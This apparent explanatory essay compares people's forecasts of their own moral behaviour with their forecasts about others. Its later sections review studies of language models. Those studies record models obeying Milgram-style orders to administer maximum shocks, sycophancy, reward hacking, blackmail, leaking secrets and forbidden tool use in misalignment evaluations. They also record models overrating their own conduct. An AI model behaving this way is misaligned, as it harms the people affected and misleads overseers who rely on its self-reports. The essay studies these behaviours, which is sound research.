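For obeying, the forecast about others was 15 points closer to the truth than the self-forecast, but it was still 58 points too low. Looking only at the gap between the two forecasts would miss a shared error nearly four times as large. For whistle-blowing, the forecast about others was also closer to the truth, but it was still about four times the actual rate.

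Students' forecasts for themselves were closer to the actual rate of refusal than their forecasts for the average student, but this doesn't show that they understood themselves better. Most students who expected to defy the experimenter expected to report him, which left fewer to say they would simply refuse. Counting both refusing and reporting, 96% predicted that they would defy him and 81% predicted that the average student would, but 23.5% of participants did.

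The 58 points may overstate the error, because the 18.8% is the share of respondents who thought the average student would obey, not an estimate of how many students would. Someone who expected 45% of students to obey, 50% to refuse and 5% to blow the whistle would presumably have answered "refuse". In the extreme case where everyone who answered "obey" expected all students to obey and everyone else expected 50% to, the average forecast would be 59%, only 17 points too low.

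The same allowance for self-forecasts gives at most 52%, still 25 points too low. Having to pick one answer may explain the error in the daffodil study, but not in Amsterdam, since a student who correctly put her chance of obeying at 76.5% would have said she would obey. The Yale seniors forecast numbers of people instead of picking one answer, so their 64-point error is the firmer evidence that forecasts about others can fail badly.

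Forecasters may also have found it easier to think of reporting the experimenter than participants did. A written description mentions the mailbox and the forms, while participants had to notice them and realise what they could do. Bocchiaro and colleagues suggest that some who refused never considered reporting the experimenter. This difference could account for part of the error about whistle-blowing, but it can't explain why so few participants refused, even though they could leave without penalty and the people at risk were fellow students they had named themselves.

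There is also little evidence that principled people can safely assume they would disobey. The researchers measured six broad personality traits, including honesty and conscientiousness, and how participants preferred to divide benefits between themselves and others. None of these distinguished those who obeyed from those who refused or blew the whistle. But only 21 people refused and 14 blew the whistle, so the study could easily have missed a real difference, and the researchers say they would have needed a larger sample to detect one.

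Following Dunning's advice to rely on the forecast about others would therefore help only a little here. The Amsterdam students' forecast for obeying would rise from 3.6% to 18.8%, still far below the measured rate of 76.5%. Their forecast for refusing would rise from 32% to 44%, further from the 14% who refused.

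## Why people misjudge themselves, and when the pattern reverses

People overestimate their own generosity and defiance, usually by more than they overestimate other people's. Psychologists have proposed several overlapping explanations based on different experiments.

### Circumstances that seem to affect only other people

One explanation is that people know how circumstances sway behaviour but don't apply that knowledge to themselves. Emily Balcetis and David Dunning tested this with an experiment in which a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces, apparently by accident, in front of students who were either alone or in groups of three. People are less likely to help in a group, because each person hesitates, sees the others hesitating and takes that as a cue to do nothing. Balcetis and Dunning described both situations to some students, who predicted how likely they were to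 help and what percentage of other students would. The researchers then ran the experiment and recorded how many people helped.

| | Alone | In a group of three | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | about 90 | about 90 | 0 |
| O | 72 | 50 | −22 |
| B | 50 | 23 | −27 |
| S − B | +40 | +67 | +27 |
| O − B | +22 | +27 | +5 |

The students were also too optimistic about their peers, by more than 20 points in both versions, but their forecasts for peers captured about four-fifths of the 27-point drop in helping. Their forecasts for themselves didn't change, so their error about themselves grew by all 27 points.

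*Why we're better at predicting other people's behaviour than our own* (Jarrett, 2012) describes the other two experiments, which had the same pattern. Students put in a bad mood by boring videos gave 23% less to charity, and students who marked their own quizzes anonymously cheated more. Forecasters expected mood and anonymity to affect their peers, though less than they actually did, and expected neither to affect themselves.

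The jigsaw forecasters saw both versions, which gave them a hint that group size mattered. This may have made their forecasts for others more sensitive to group size than if each student had seen only one version, but it can't explain why the same hint didn't change their self-forecasts.

A more serious problem is that the students gave a likelihood for one person (themselves) but a percentage for a group (their peers). When Critcher and Dunning asked about academic honesty, people were 14 points more favourable about one random student than about students in general. A similar effect here could account for most of the 18-point gap between S and O for a student who is alone, but only about a third of the 40-point gap in the group. It also can't explain the voting study, in which peers judged one particular student and their predictions were still 23 points below that student's own. The difference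 between thinking about a person and thinking about a population probably explains some of the self-other asymmetry, but not all of it.

*Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2007) offers an explanation for why people readily see bias in others but deny their own, a habit closely related to exempting themselves from the predictions they make about others. They look inward for signs of bias and find none, because bias tends to work outside awareness. They also believe they see things as they are, so they conclude that anyone who disagrees is biased. Looking inward could also mislead people about helping. A student who imagines the spilled box finds a wish to help and no hesitation, since the hesitation only arises once she is in the room. She can't look inside her peers, so she predicts their behavior from what she has seen people do. Dunning describes something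 similar with charity. People treat giving as a matter of character until they have a chance to give, and then they explain their own behavior by the circumstances.

This seems to conflict with the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to attribute other people's behaviour to character and overlook the situation, but explaining what one person has just done is a different task from predicting how many people will act in a situation that a researcher has described. In-Mind's *Why do we so often ignore the influence of situations on behavior?* illustrates the error with a quiet bus passenger whom others take to be aloof, although hardly anyone chats loudly to strangers on a bus. In-Mind also notes that people can correct their first impression if they have the time and inclination, and people answering a questionnaire have the time.

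Still, people foresee only some of the ways circumstances affect others. The students knew that groups inhibit people and that a bad mood makes people less generous, which they could have learned from everyday life. The Yale seniors who read about Milgram's experiment had probably never seen anything like it, and they gave almost no weight to the experimenter's orders.

### Intentions and track records

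Koehler and Poon (2006) proposed that people base self-forecasts on the strength of their current intentions and adjust too little for factors that affect whether they follow through. In one experiment, they asked people how likely they were to take part in a future web survey for a student's research project. They told some people that the student couldn't complete the project without their help, and others only that their help would be useful. The stronger appeal raised people's intentions and forecasts but had relatively little effect on how many took part. A reminder just before the survey began barely changed the forecasts but substantially raised participation.

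Simply forgetting about obstacles does not seem to explain why people's forecasts are too optimistic, because reminders did not lower the forecasts in three studies. In the first, shoppers leaving a hardware store with supplies for a home or garden project estimated their chance of finishing within 30 days. Among those the researchers could trace afterwards, the average estimate was 92%, and 75% finished. In the second, a telephone survey about projects and leisure activities that people had not yet started, the average forecast was 67%, but only 31% had completed them three months later. Some people in both studies rated the likely obstacles and competing demands before making a forecast, and their forecasts were no lower. In the third, students who had read a list of specific obstacles to giving blood, such as forgetting or being afraid of needles, agreed more readily that such things might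 stop them, but they gave much the same forecasts as everyone else.

These studies support Koehler and Poon's account over the idea that people never think of obstacles. Participants allowed reasonably well for the obstacles they could name, but they gave too much weight to their intentions, which only weakly predicted whether they completed the project (a correlation of about .22 in both studies). Shoppers with the strongest possible intention forecast a 97% chance of finishing, 24 points higher than the 73% forecast by the rest, but their actual completion rate was only 16 points higher.

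People can't consult someone else's intentions as they can their own, which may be an advantage when predicting what that person will do. Helzer and Dunning (2012), in *Why and when peer prediction is superior to self-prediction*, compared self-predictions with peer predictions in three studies. *Others’ predictions of your performance are usually more accurate*, a discussion forum post, describes one in which Cornell undergraduates predicted their next exam grade and an anonymous peer predicted it from a previous score alone. Dunning reports that students gave too much weight to their target score when predicting their own grade, but relied appropriately on past achievement when predicting someone else's. Self-predictions and peer predictions correlated equally well with the actual grades, but peer predictions were less over-optimistic.

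Dunning also describes a study in which Koehler and two colleagues offered people a service that gave them savings tips and monitored their finances. People thought the service would make almost no difference to whether they kept to their own budget, because they believed that depended on how much they wanted to save. They expected it to make other people 17% more likely to meet their goals. It made a randomly assigned sample roughly 11% more likely to meet theirs. People's forecast for others was therefore more accurate than their forecast for themselves, but by only about 5 points.

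People show the same over-optimism about tasks that aren't moral, such as painting a living room, building a fence or passing an exam, so it doesn't require a wish to seem good. Moral acts may simply be ones that nearly everyone intends to do.

### Culture or inequality

If people overrate themselves because they give their own will more weight than their circumstances, the error should be smaller where people are brought up to think more about their obligations to others. *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (Balcetis, Dunning and Miller, 2008) reports four studies that tested this, one of which seems to be the study of children and candies on Mallorca. People from individualist cultures overestimated how generously they would redistribute a reward, how likely they were to donate money, and how well they would avoid being rude. People from collectivist cultures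 were generally more accurate about themselves, and both groups were roughly right about their peers. The difference remained in the fourth study, where both sets of people came from the same cultural group, which makes it harder to attribute to other differences between countries.

However, people from collectivist cultures may predict their own behavior more accurately without knowing themselves better. Their predictions could be more modest because they have better self-knowledge, or they could simply feel more bound to do what they told a researcher they would do. Sherman's experiments, in which making a forecast changed what people later did, suggest that the second explanation is a real possibility.

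*Economic inequality is linked to biased self-perception* (Bownds, 2011) summarises a study of 1,625 people across five continents that proposes a rival explanation for the cultural difference, economic inequality rather than collectivism. The study measured how much people exaggerate their good qualities relative to others, which is a gap between two opinions. It didn't compare people's forecasts with their behaviour, so it may not explain the same thing as the work by Balcetis and colleagues.

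### What self-knowledge is good for

Dunning says that one plausible idea fails in tests: that people who are too optimistic about themselves still know better than anyone else whether they will act. For example, people who say they will vote could be much more likely to vote than those who say they won't, even if outsiders couldn't tell the two groups apart. But in the voting study, self-forecasts (r = .51) did barely better than peers' forecasts (r = .48).

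Suppose 61% of a class votes, and a forecaster splits the class into the half more likely to vote and the half less likely to. If that split correlates with voting at .5, about 85% of the first half will vote and about 37% of the second. So both kinds of forecast were fairly useful for telling voters from non-voters, and the difference between them was negligible.

The correlation of .51 cannot come from yes-or-no forecasts in the class where 90% of students said they would vote and 61% did. Even if every student who predicted they wouldn't vote had stayed home, the correlation would have been only .42. The .51 must come from finer ratings of likelihood or from a different group of voters.

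Epley and Dunning concluded in their 2006 paper, *The mixed blessings of self-knowledge in behavioral prediction: Enhanced discrimination but exacerbated bias*, that knowing more about themselves makes people's predictions better at distinguishing those who will act from those who won't, but increases the error in the overall level they predict.

The improvement in the voting figures is small, but the students' own forecasts were far more over-optimistic than their peers'. People therefore seem able to pass on most of the information that separates voters from non-voters without passing on their extra optimism.

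People who know someone well can make better predictions about that person than the person does. According to Dunning, roommates and parents predict how long a student's romance will last better than the student does. Supervisors and peers predict surgical residents' final exam results better than the residents do, and peer ratings predict early promotion in the Navy better than officers' impressions of themselves.

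Simine Vazire's Self–Other Knowledge Asymmetry model, described in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), predicts that people are the best judges of their own inner lives, such as how anxious or optimistic they are, because thoughts and feelings are hard for others to judge. Others who know them well should be better judges of their visible behaviour, such as how funny or assertive they are. Buying a flower and refusing an order are visible behaviours, so on this model acquaintances should predict them at least as well as the person does.

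People can also misjudge others because they know only their own inner lives. Dunning gives the example of students who drink along with the crowd because they don't realise that others share their doubts about heavy drinking. Students also overestimate how comfortable their peers are with casual sex.

### When people behave better than they forecast

Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011), in *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, found that participants underestimated their own honesty. They offered students at the University of Toronto $5 for getting at least 10 of 15 tedious arithmetic problems right. They told the students that a software glitch would show the answer to any problem if they pressed the space bar, and that nobody could tell who had done so. Another group saw the same problems one at a time and predicted for each whether they would reveal the answer.

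The students who took the test cheated on 0.96 problems on average, while the forecasters expected to cheat on 4.82. S is therefore 32% and B is 6%, a level error of +26 points for a harmful act. The comparison rests on only 39 people, but in a pilot study with 127, forecasters who gave a single total for the whole test also predicted too much cheating. According to a footnote, the result remained significant after the researchers excluded some participants, but the statistic given there, F(1, 35) = 1.84, is far from significant. It looks like a misprint, since the main result was F(1, 37) = 10.43 and removing two people would rarely change it so much.

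Teper and colleagues argue that the forecasters didn't anticipate how they would feel. The researchers had attached sensors to everyone and kept recording after saying they had stopped. Students who had the chance to cheat were more aroused than the forecasters. A third group did the arithmetic with no way to cheat, so the researchers could separate the effect of temptation from that of hard sums. One measure, based on how heart rate varies with breathing, rose only in the students who could cheat, which supports the argument. Another, based on sweating, didn't differ reliably between those students and the group that couldn't cheat.

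The first experiment measured arousal but didn't change it, so it couldn't show that arousal caused the honesty. Later work provides better evidence. In *Perceptions of Affect Shape the Gap Between Moral Behaviors and Moral Forecasts*, Teper, Tullett and colleagues again found that forecasters predicted significantly more cheating than occurred. Teper reports in her own account of this research that forecasters predicted more accurately when the team made them believe their hearts were beating quickly.

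This explanation could also cover the earlier findings. If people underestimate how strongly they will feel, the direction of their error depends on what the feeling makes them do. Guilt or nerves may stop a student from pressing the space bar. Awkwardness may stop another from getting up to help with the jigsaw, and fear of making a scene may keep a teacher in Milgram's laboratory pressing the switches. Teper and colleagues similarly suggest that emotions sometimes increase moral behaviour and sometimes undermine it. The weakness of this explanation is that it can fit either result afterwards. Predicting the direction of an error would require knowing beforehand which feeling will determine what people do.

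Cheating doesn't always reverse the pattern. Jarrett writes that people overestimated their own altruism in all three of Balcetis and Dunning's experiments, including one about cheating on a self-marked quiz.

The Toronto forecasters may also have described themselves as more selfish than they are. Miller (2001), in *The norm of self-interest*, argues that Western cultures have a norm that self-interest both is and ought to be a powerful motive, and that the norm leads people to act and speak as though they care more about material gain than they do. Ylikoski (2022), in *Understanding the norm of self-interest*, calls the belief behind this norm a pseudo-scientific folk theory. A student who says she would take an easy $5 may be giving the answer she thinks any sensible person would give. The heartbeat result counts against this as the whole explanation, since a fast pulse shouldn't make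 anyone less likely to follow the norm.

Such a norm should also affect what people expect of others. Miller and Ratner (1998) argued that people overestimate how far self-interest governs what others think and do. *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) is the largest test that bears on this. Research assistants handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels, post offices and other institutions in 355 cities in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owners of 40% of the wallets with no money and 51% of those containing the equivalent of $13.45. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15.

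They then asked 299 members of the public and 279 academic economists to predict the rates in the United States. The table compares, in per cent, these forecasts with the rates for the three countries together.

| Money in the wallet | Public's forecast (O) | Economists' forecast (O) | Reported (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 69 | 46 |
| $13.45 | 65 | 69 | 61 |
| $94.15 | 55 | 66 | 72 |

The serious error, made by both the public and the economists, was getting the direction of the trend wrong. The public's forecasts correlate with the measured rates at −.99 and the economists' at −.82, though with only three amounts these correlations show little beyond the wrong direction. The public's forecast was 17 points too low for the fullest wallets but 27 points too high for the empty ones, and it averaged 64% across all three amounts, against a measured 60%. Cohn's statement in the University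 of Zurich's announcement of the study, "We mistakenly assume that our fellow human beings are selfish," is therefore only partly right.

The forecasters expected greed to grow with the amount of money in a wallet, but they seem to have given little weight to the discomfort of feeling like a thief. In surveys, people told Cohn and colleagues that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Concern for the owner also mattered, since wallets with a key, which is useless to anyone else, were 9 percentage points more likely to be returned than wallets without one.

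The forecasters may also have pictured finding a wallet alone in the street, rather than being handed one as the staff were. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education site at the University of Texas, suggests that staff may have taken a cue from the person who handed the wallet in, who had evidently decided not to keep it. That cue would not explain why more money led to more honesty, because the person handing in the wallet behaved the same way however much money it held.

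Neither study shows that self-forecasts were more accurate than other-forecasts, because neither reported both for the same act. Teper and colleagues compared behaviour with self-forecasts, and Cohn and colleagues compared it with other-forecasts. The Toronto students might have expected even more cheating from their peers, and the people who misjudged what others would do with lost wallets might have been just as wrong about themselves. The studies do show that people can underestimate their own good behaviour and misjudge how circumstances affect others. This weakens any rule that the forecast for others will be right, or that it is always safe to lower a self-forecast.

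### Is a flattering self-forecast always wrong?

Patrick Heck and Joachim Krueger object that psychologists often treat a favourable view of oneself as a mistake without checking whether it is accurate. In *Social Perception of Self-Enhancement Bias and Error*, they separate bias, which is thinking oneself better than average, from error, which is thinking so and being wrong. This gives four types of people, depending on whether they think they are better than average and whether they actually are.

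| | Is better than average | Is not |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks so | Hit | False alarm |
| Does not think so | Miss | Correct rejection |

In one example, Enzo rates his own intelligence at 8 out of 10 and other people's at 5, while his peers rate his at 7. He shows bias because he rates himself higher than he rates others, and error because he rates himself higher than his peers do. If his peers had also given him an 8, he would still show bias but not error. In a study by Heck and Krueger, roughly half of the participants showed bias and only a minority showed error.

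The objection can be tested where researchers measured behaviour. If not everyone does a good act, anyone who forecasts doing it is claiming to do better than average, and her forecast is a false alarm if she doesn't do it. The number of false alarms is at least the number of people who forecast the act minus the number who did it. By this measure, at least about half of the people who predicted they would buy daffodils were wrong, as were at least 32% of the students who said they would vote. At least 27% of the people who said they would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma would also have been wrong, assuming they would have behaved like the players. In Amsterdam, where a separate group made the forecasts, at least 76% of those who expected to defy the experimenter would have been wrong if they had behaved like the participants.

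So Heck and Krueger may be right about cooperation and voting, where most people who made flattering forecasts about themselves could have been correct. Their objection is much weaker for defying authority, where most would have been wrong. And although a particular voter may not have been fooling herself, the objection doesn't make the average self-forecast a more accurate estimate of turnout.

Heck and Krueger also point out that the gap between S and O can arise without vanity. Suppose people think well of themselves and, knowing less about others, assume that others are somewhat like them. Someone who gives herself an 80% chance of helping might then give other people 65%, halfway between her own figure and 50%. Her gap is 15 points, although she has no wish to look better than anyone else. For acts that she thinks she is unlikely to do, the same habit would make her rate others as more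 likely to do them than she is.

Projecting from oneself could explain part of the gap in most of the studies, but not the change in the jigsaw experiment. The students' forecasts for themselves were about 90% both alone and in the group, so if they had only been projecting, their forecast for others would have stayed at 72% instead of falling to 50%.

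## What models say people would do and what they say they would do

The students in the jigsaw experiment expected a group to stop other people from helping, but not themselves. Language models answer similarly about reporting a crime. They predict that friendship and family ties keep many people from reporting it, but nearly always answer that they would report it themselves. The main evidence comes from *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), which collected forecasts but did not measure anyone's behaviour.

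### Reporting a friend's crime

The researchers wrote short scenarios in which someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. They varied how serious the crime was and whether the offender was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. The frauds ranged from adding $20 to a travel expense to using fabricated slips to add $20,000 to a department's travel budget. With several wordings of each, there were 432 scenarios.

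Each scenario ended with one of three questions: "Is it right to report it in that situation?", "Do people report it in that situation?" or "Do you report it in that situation?" This made 1,296 prompts. The model had to answer yes or no and then give a reason. The researchers tested six models released in 2024 and 2025: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

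On average, the models answered yes more than 90% of the time when asked whether reporting is right, and also when asked whether they would report. When asked whether people would report, they answered yes about 50% of the time. The gap between the models' answers about themselves and about people is therefore at least 40 points, compared with the Amsterdam students' self-other gap of 27 points for blowing the whistle.

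On all three questions, models answered yes more often for serious crimes and less often when the offender was close to the witness. But their answers about people varied much more with the circumstances than their answers to the other two questions. In one scenario, a best friend breaks into a house and steals the valuables. o3-mini answered yes when asked whether reporting this is right, explaining that "Personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act." It answered no when asked whether people report it, because loyalty to a friend "may override the impulse to report".

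The researchers also counted the moral words in the models' reasons, using a dictionary that assigns words to values such as care, fairness and loyalty. Loyalty words made up a larger share of the moral words in the reasons about people, and that share rose as the offender became closer to the witness. The reasons about the models' own conduct used similar moral vocabulary to those about what is right. These counts are crude, since an average reason contained fewer than six words from the dictionary, and the dictionary lists "betrayal" under fairness but "betraying" under loyalty. A program that scores the whole text showed the same pattern.

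The reasons don't necessarily explain the answers, though. The required format put the yes or no first, so the reason may only justify an answer the model had already given.

### Why the gap doesn't show who is wrong

The model's answer to "Do you report it?" is a prediction of its own behaviour, though the paper calls it a decision. No model encountered a real crime or had any means of reporting one. To measure behaviour, researchers would have to let a model find evidence of fraud while doing another task, give it an email account, and count how often it told anyone.

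Without that measurement, nobody can tell whether the models overrate themselves, misjudge people, or would report more crimes than people do. The last is plausible because a model doesn't risk losing a brother by reporting him.

The paper tests the models' forecasts about people by comparing the models' answers with those of four annotators who read 80 of the cases. But the annotators decided whether each case *should* be reported, which is the first of the three questions, not the second. The models ranked the cases much as the annotators did, with an average rank correlation of .94, as one would expect if both simply treated serious crimes by strangers as the clearest cases for reporting. The level of reporting matched less well, with an average difference of 23 points in the main text and 25 in the appendix.

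Even a perfect match would have shown only that the models can predict what four people approve of, and people's approval is a poor predictor of their behaviour. Nearly all the Amsterdam students expected to defy the experimenter, but most participants obeyed him. In the paper's limitations section, the researchers acknowledge that they collected no human responses to their scenarios, so they can't say how accurately the models predict real behaviour.

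The yes-or-no format could also exaggerate the gap, as it could for the daffodil forecasts. If models answer yes whenever they put the likelihood above 50%, then 50% yes answers about people could mean an average forecast anywhere from 25% to 75%, and 90% yes answers about themselves could mean an average anywhere from 45% to 95%. These ranges overlap, so the answers are consistent with no gap in likelihoods. That seems unlikely, because models would have to be close to undecided about nearly every case in which they answered yes about themselves. But the gap could easily be much smaller than 40 points, and the researchers could have avoided this doubt by asking for a percentage.

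It is also unclear whom the third question is about. In the prompts, "someone" witnesses a crime by "their" friend or parent, and the model then has to say whether "you" report it. A model could read this as asking it to take the witness's place, or it could answer as an outsider who has heard about the crime and owes the offender nothing. On the second reading, the three questions don't concern the same act, and the self-forecast should be higher. The models did answer yes about themselves less often when the offender was closer to the witness, so the relationship had some effect on their answers. A prompt that began "Your best friend" would have removed the ambiguity.

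DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a usable answer to "Do you report it?" only 81.7% of the time, compared with more than 99% for the other two questions. The paper attributes unusable answers mainly to technical failures, but those should have affected all three questions equally. Perhaps the model sometimes objected that it is an AI and can't witness anything. The missing answers can't explain the result, because counting them all as no would lower the average across the six models by about 3 points.

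The size of the gap may also depend on a model's training, since it varied among versions of OLMo, a family of open models that the researchers tested separately.

### Rating oneself and choosing

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared how altruistic 24 models say they are with how altruistically they choose. It concluded that the models overrate their altruism, claiming 77.5% and showing 65.6%.

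The 65.6% comes from 17 scenarios that each offered a selfish option and a generous one. In one, the choice was between relaxing on a free Saturday and helping a neighbour move, and in another it was between waiting for help and swimming out to a drowning stranger. Each model answered every scenario three times with a single letter. Andric removed a balanced option after every model chose it every time in a pilot study. Without it, the share of generous choices ranged from 47.9% for Mistral Nemo to 85.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

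The 77.5% comes from a questionnaire. The models rated 15 statements about their own altruism from 1 to 7, and the average score was 5.65. Andric turned this into a percentage by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6, so that a score of 1 becomes 0% and a score of 7 becomes 100%:

(5.65 − 1) / 6 = 0.775

The reported gap of 11.9 points is the difference between this figure and the share of generous choices. By this measure, 22 of the 24 models overrated themselves, 18 of them by more than 5 points, and the other two underrated themselves.

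This calculation treats a rating as a frequency, so a model that scores 4 should choose generously half the time and one that scores 7 should always do so. One of the statements is "I sometimes recommend that users give up enjoyable opportunities" when this would do much more good for others. A model that recommends this in a third of such cases could truthfully rate the statement 7, which the formula converts to 100%. On the original scale, 65.6% corresponds to a score of 4.94, so the whole gap is 0.71 points on a seven-point scale.

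The models' measured generosity also depends on which scenarios the researcher picks. Each scenario counts for about 6 points, so the gap would have disappeared if the models had chosen generously in two more of them. With slightly easier scenarios, the models' predictions about themselves would have looked accurate, and with harder ones, they would have overestimated their generosity by twice as much. The daffodil study doesn't have this problem, because its forecasts and its measurement were both about buying a flower.

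The statements and scenarios in Andric's test also concern different acts. To discourage evasive answers, Andric told the model in the scenarios that it was advising a friend, and acknowledges that this measures what models recommend to others, not what they would do themselves. Many of the statements are about advice too, since they describe how the assistant advises users. But a model that encourages users to do small favours, as one statement describes, is not inconsistent if it doesn't tell a friend to give away all of his $100.

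Andric raises the possibility that the models also tended to agree with statements regardless of their content. Only three of the 15 statements describe selfish behaviour, and he reversed the scores for those. A model that gave every statement a 7 would therefore average 5.8, or 80%, slightly above the actual mean. Agreeing with everything can't be the whole explanation, because 13 of the models scored above 80%, which required disagreeing with some of the selfish statements. A milder tendency to agree could still have raised all the scores.

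Comparisons between models avoid the conversion problem, because rescaling the ratings doesn't change the models' order. Grok 4 Fast rated itself higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did (89% against 81%) but chose generously far less often (56% against 85%), so someone who relied on their self-ratings would have picked the less generous model. Across all 24 models, self-ratings and choices correlated at r = .36 (p = .08, not statistically significant). The confidence interval runs from −.04 to .66, so the true correlation could be zero, or it could be higher than the .51 for self-forecasts of voting. The estimate also depends partly on one model, gpt-oss-120b, which scored low on both measures. Leaving it out reduces the correlation to about .24.

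Andric didn't ask the models about people or other models, so his study doesn't measure a self-other gap. It comes closer than the whistle-blowing study to showing that models overrate their own behavior, because it includes some measure of choice. However, the 11.9 points shouldn't be read as a level error.

### Obedience experiments and money games

Several teams have run versions of Milgram's obedience experiment on models, which measures behaviour more clearly than having them choose between two letters. Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, had 11 freely downloadable models play the teacher, with 12 shock buttons. Simple programs with prewritten lines played the experimenter and the learner. If a model refused, the experimenter insisted, up to five times over the session. In the plainest version,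 the models pressed the last button in 65 of 330 runs (20%), and three models accounted for 63 of those runs.

Pihlakas and Dagohoy didn't ask models to forecast their own behavior, but we can test a hypothetical forecast against their results. Suppose every model had forecast a flattering 0% chance of pressing the last button. That would have been exactly right for six of the 11 models, 3 percentage points too low for two, and 50, 67 and 93 points too low for the other three. The same self-forecast can therefore be accurate for one model and far off for another, and an average over all 11 would hide this.

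Another team found much more obedience. In a Calcalist interview, *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa says that 79% of the AI agents in his team's version went to 450 volts over 80 runs. The agents ran on two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi. The 59-point difference from Pihlakas and Dagohoy's result has several possible causes, because both the models and the procedure differed. For example, if a model refused because it was an AI, Ben-Zion's team told it to imagine that it was human. Some of the runs may therefore show how a model plays a person, so it is hard to say whether they should match a model's forecast about itself or its forecast about people.

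Ben-Zion's team also asked the agents afterwards how moral their actions had been, and the agents rated the stronger shocks as less moral. The whistle-blowing study asked models for a similar judgement about what was right, and their predictions of their own behaviour closely followed their answers. If models can give 450 volts and then judge it worse than 300, self-predictions that mostly repeat moral judgements are likely to be too favourable. This is only suggestive, since nobody has tested the same models on both tasks, and the figures come from a press interview.

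Only one of the obedience studies contains anything like a forecast about people. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) used an early language model to play participants in Milgram's experiment, and 75 of 100 simulated participants went to the end. In Milgram's experiment 65% did, but he tested only 40 men, so the 10-point difference could easily be chance. The model's training text may well have included accounts of Milgram's results, and the researchers wrote a new scenario partly for this reason. The simulation also did not test what the model would do as itself.

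Studies of games with money also record choices without asking for forecasts. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) had models choose in the prisoner's dilemma, the Dictator Game and a public goods game, in which each member of a group decides whether to contribute to a shared pot. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) is more useful here because it gave people and models the same choice. Each could share up to 30 cents with a person whom the researchers described in one of two ways. The median human and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's median response both gave nothing under the first description and 15 cents under the second. GPT-4o's median was 15 cents under both. Judged by medians, a forecast that models are more generous than humans would have been right only for GPT-4o, and only under the first description.

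The table sets out what each of these studies recorded.

| Task | Models about themselves (S) | Models about people (O) | Models' behaviour | People's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a crime | Over 90% yes | About 50% yes | – | – |
| Altruism test | 5.65 out of 7 | – | 65.6% generous advice | – |
| Simulated Milgram participants | – | 75% obey | – | 65% (Milgram) |
| Milgram with 11 open models | – | – | 20% obey | – |
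| Milgram with AI agents | – | – | 79% obey | – |
| Sharing 30 cents | – | – | Recorded | Recorded |

As of October 2026, no known obedience or game study has a full row. The missing questions would be easy to add. For example, Pihlakas and Dagohoy could have asked each model beforehand how likely it was to press the last button, and what share of people would press it.

Scoring the answers would be harder, because how often a model obeys depends on details that a short question leaves out. In some runs, Pihlakas and Dagohoy's software deleted the models' own comments from the session record and kept only whether they had pressed the button, as companies sometimes do to save money. In the plainest version of the experiment, this change alone raised the number of runs in which DeepSeek-V3 pressed the last button from 0 to 18 of 30, so a self-forecast of 0% would have been exactly right with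 the comments kept and 60 points too low with them deleted. Refusals also often broke the required format, so the software discarded them and asked again, and the model sometimes complied the second time. *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) found that prompting GPT-4o to be highly agreeable lowered the average level at which it withdrew from a Milgram-type task from about 29 to about 6, but prompting it to be highly conscientious left that level unchanged.

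## Asking a model about itself or about AI assistants in general

Blandfort and Pawar collected both forecasts and behavior from models, whereas the whistle-blowing study collected only forecasts and the obedience studies only behavior. They measured how often models misbehaved in a range of situations, and asked each model to forecast its own rate and the rate for "capable AI agents in general". Their September 2026 preprint is the most direct test so far of whether models answer differently about themselves and which answer is the better forecast. Models forecast less misconduct for themselves than for AI agents in general, but their forecasts about themselves were no better than their forecasts about AI agents in general at identifying the situations in which they would misbehave.

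### How the test works

The study uses nine standard evaluations of model behavior. Each evaluation has multiple conditions, and researchers can measure a rate for each condition. In the sycophancy evaluation, a condition is one subject from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with 20 questions per subject.

| Evaluation | What the researchers count | Conditions in the final test |
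|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees | 23 |
| Reward hacking | Choosing an exam answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points | 23 |
| MASK | Contradicting its own belief when its instructions push it to | 9 |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under mounting pressure, although a safe one works as well | 10 |
| τ² policy | Breaking an airline's rules for a customer who keeps insisting | 7 |
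| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die when its goal is under threat | 24 |
| τ² transfer | Handing the airline customer over to a human | 7 |
| DiscrimEval | Deciding differently about loans, jobs or parole depending on the applicant's age, sex or race | 33 |
| Capability | Answering exam questions correctly | 23 |

A high rate indicates misconduct in the first six rows and good behavior in the last. Handing over a customer can be good or bad, and the DiscrimEval score is a difference between groups that can be positive or negative.

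The researchers tested twelve entries between June and August 2026. Six are small or mid-sized models, such as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The other six come from three larger models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without reasoning (working through a problem in writing before answering).

The analysis covers 93 of the 108 combinations of twelve entries and nine evaluations. It leaves out nine because the model never showed the measured behavior in any condition, so there was no order of conditions to predict. It leaves out the other six because the measured rates were too noisy, meaning that two simulated repeats of the measurement correlated at less than .5. With rates that noisy, even a perfect forecaster could reach a correlation of only about .71 (the square root of .5) with the measured rates.

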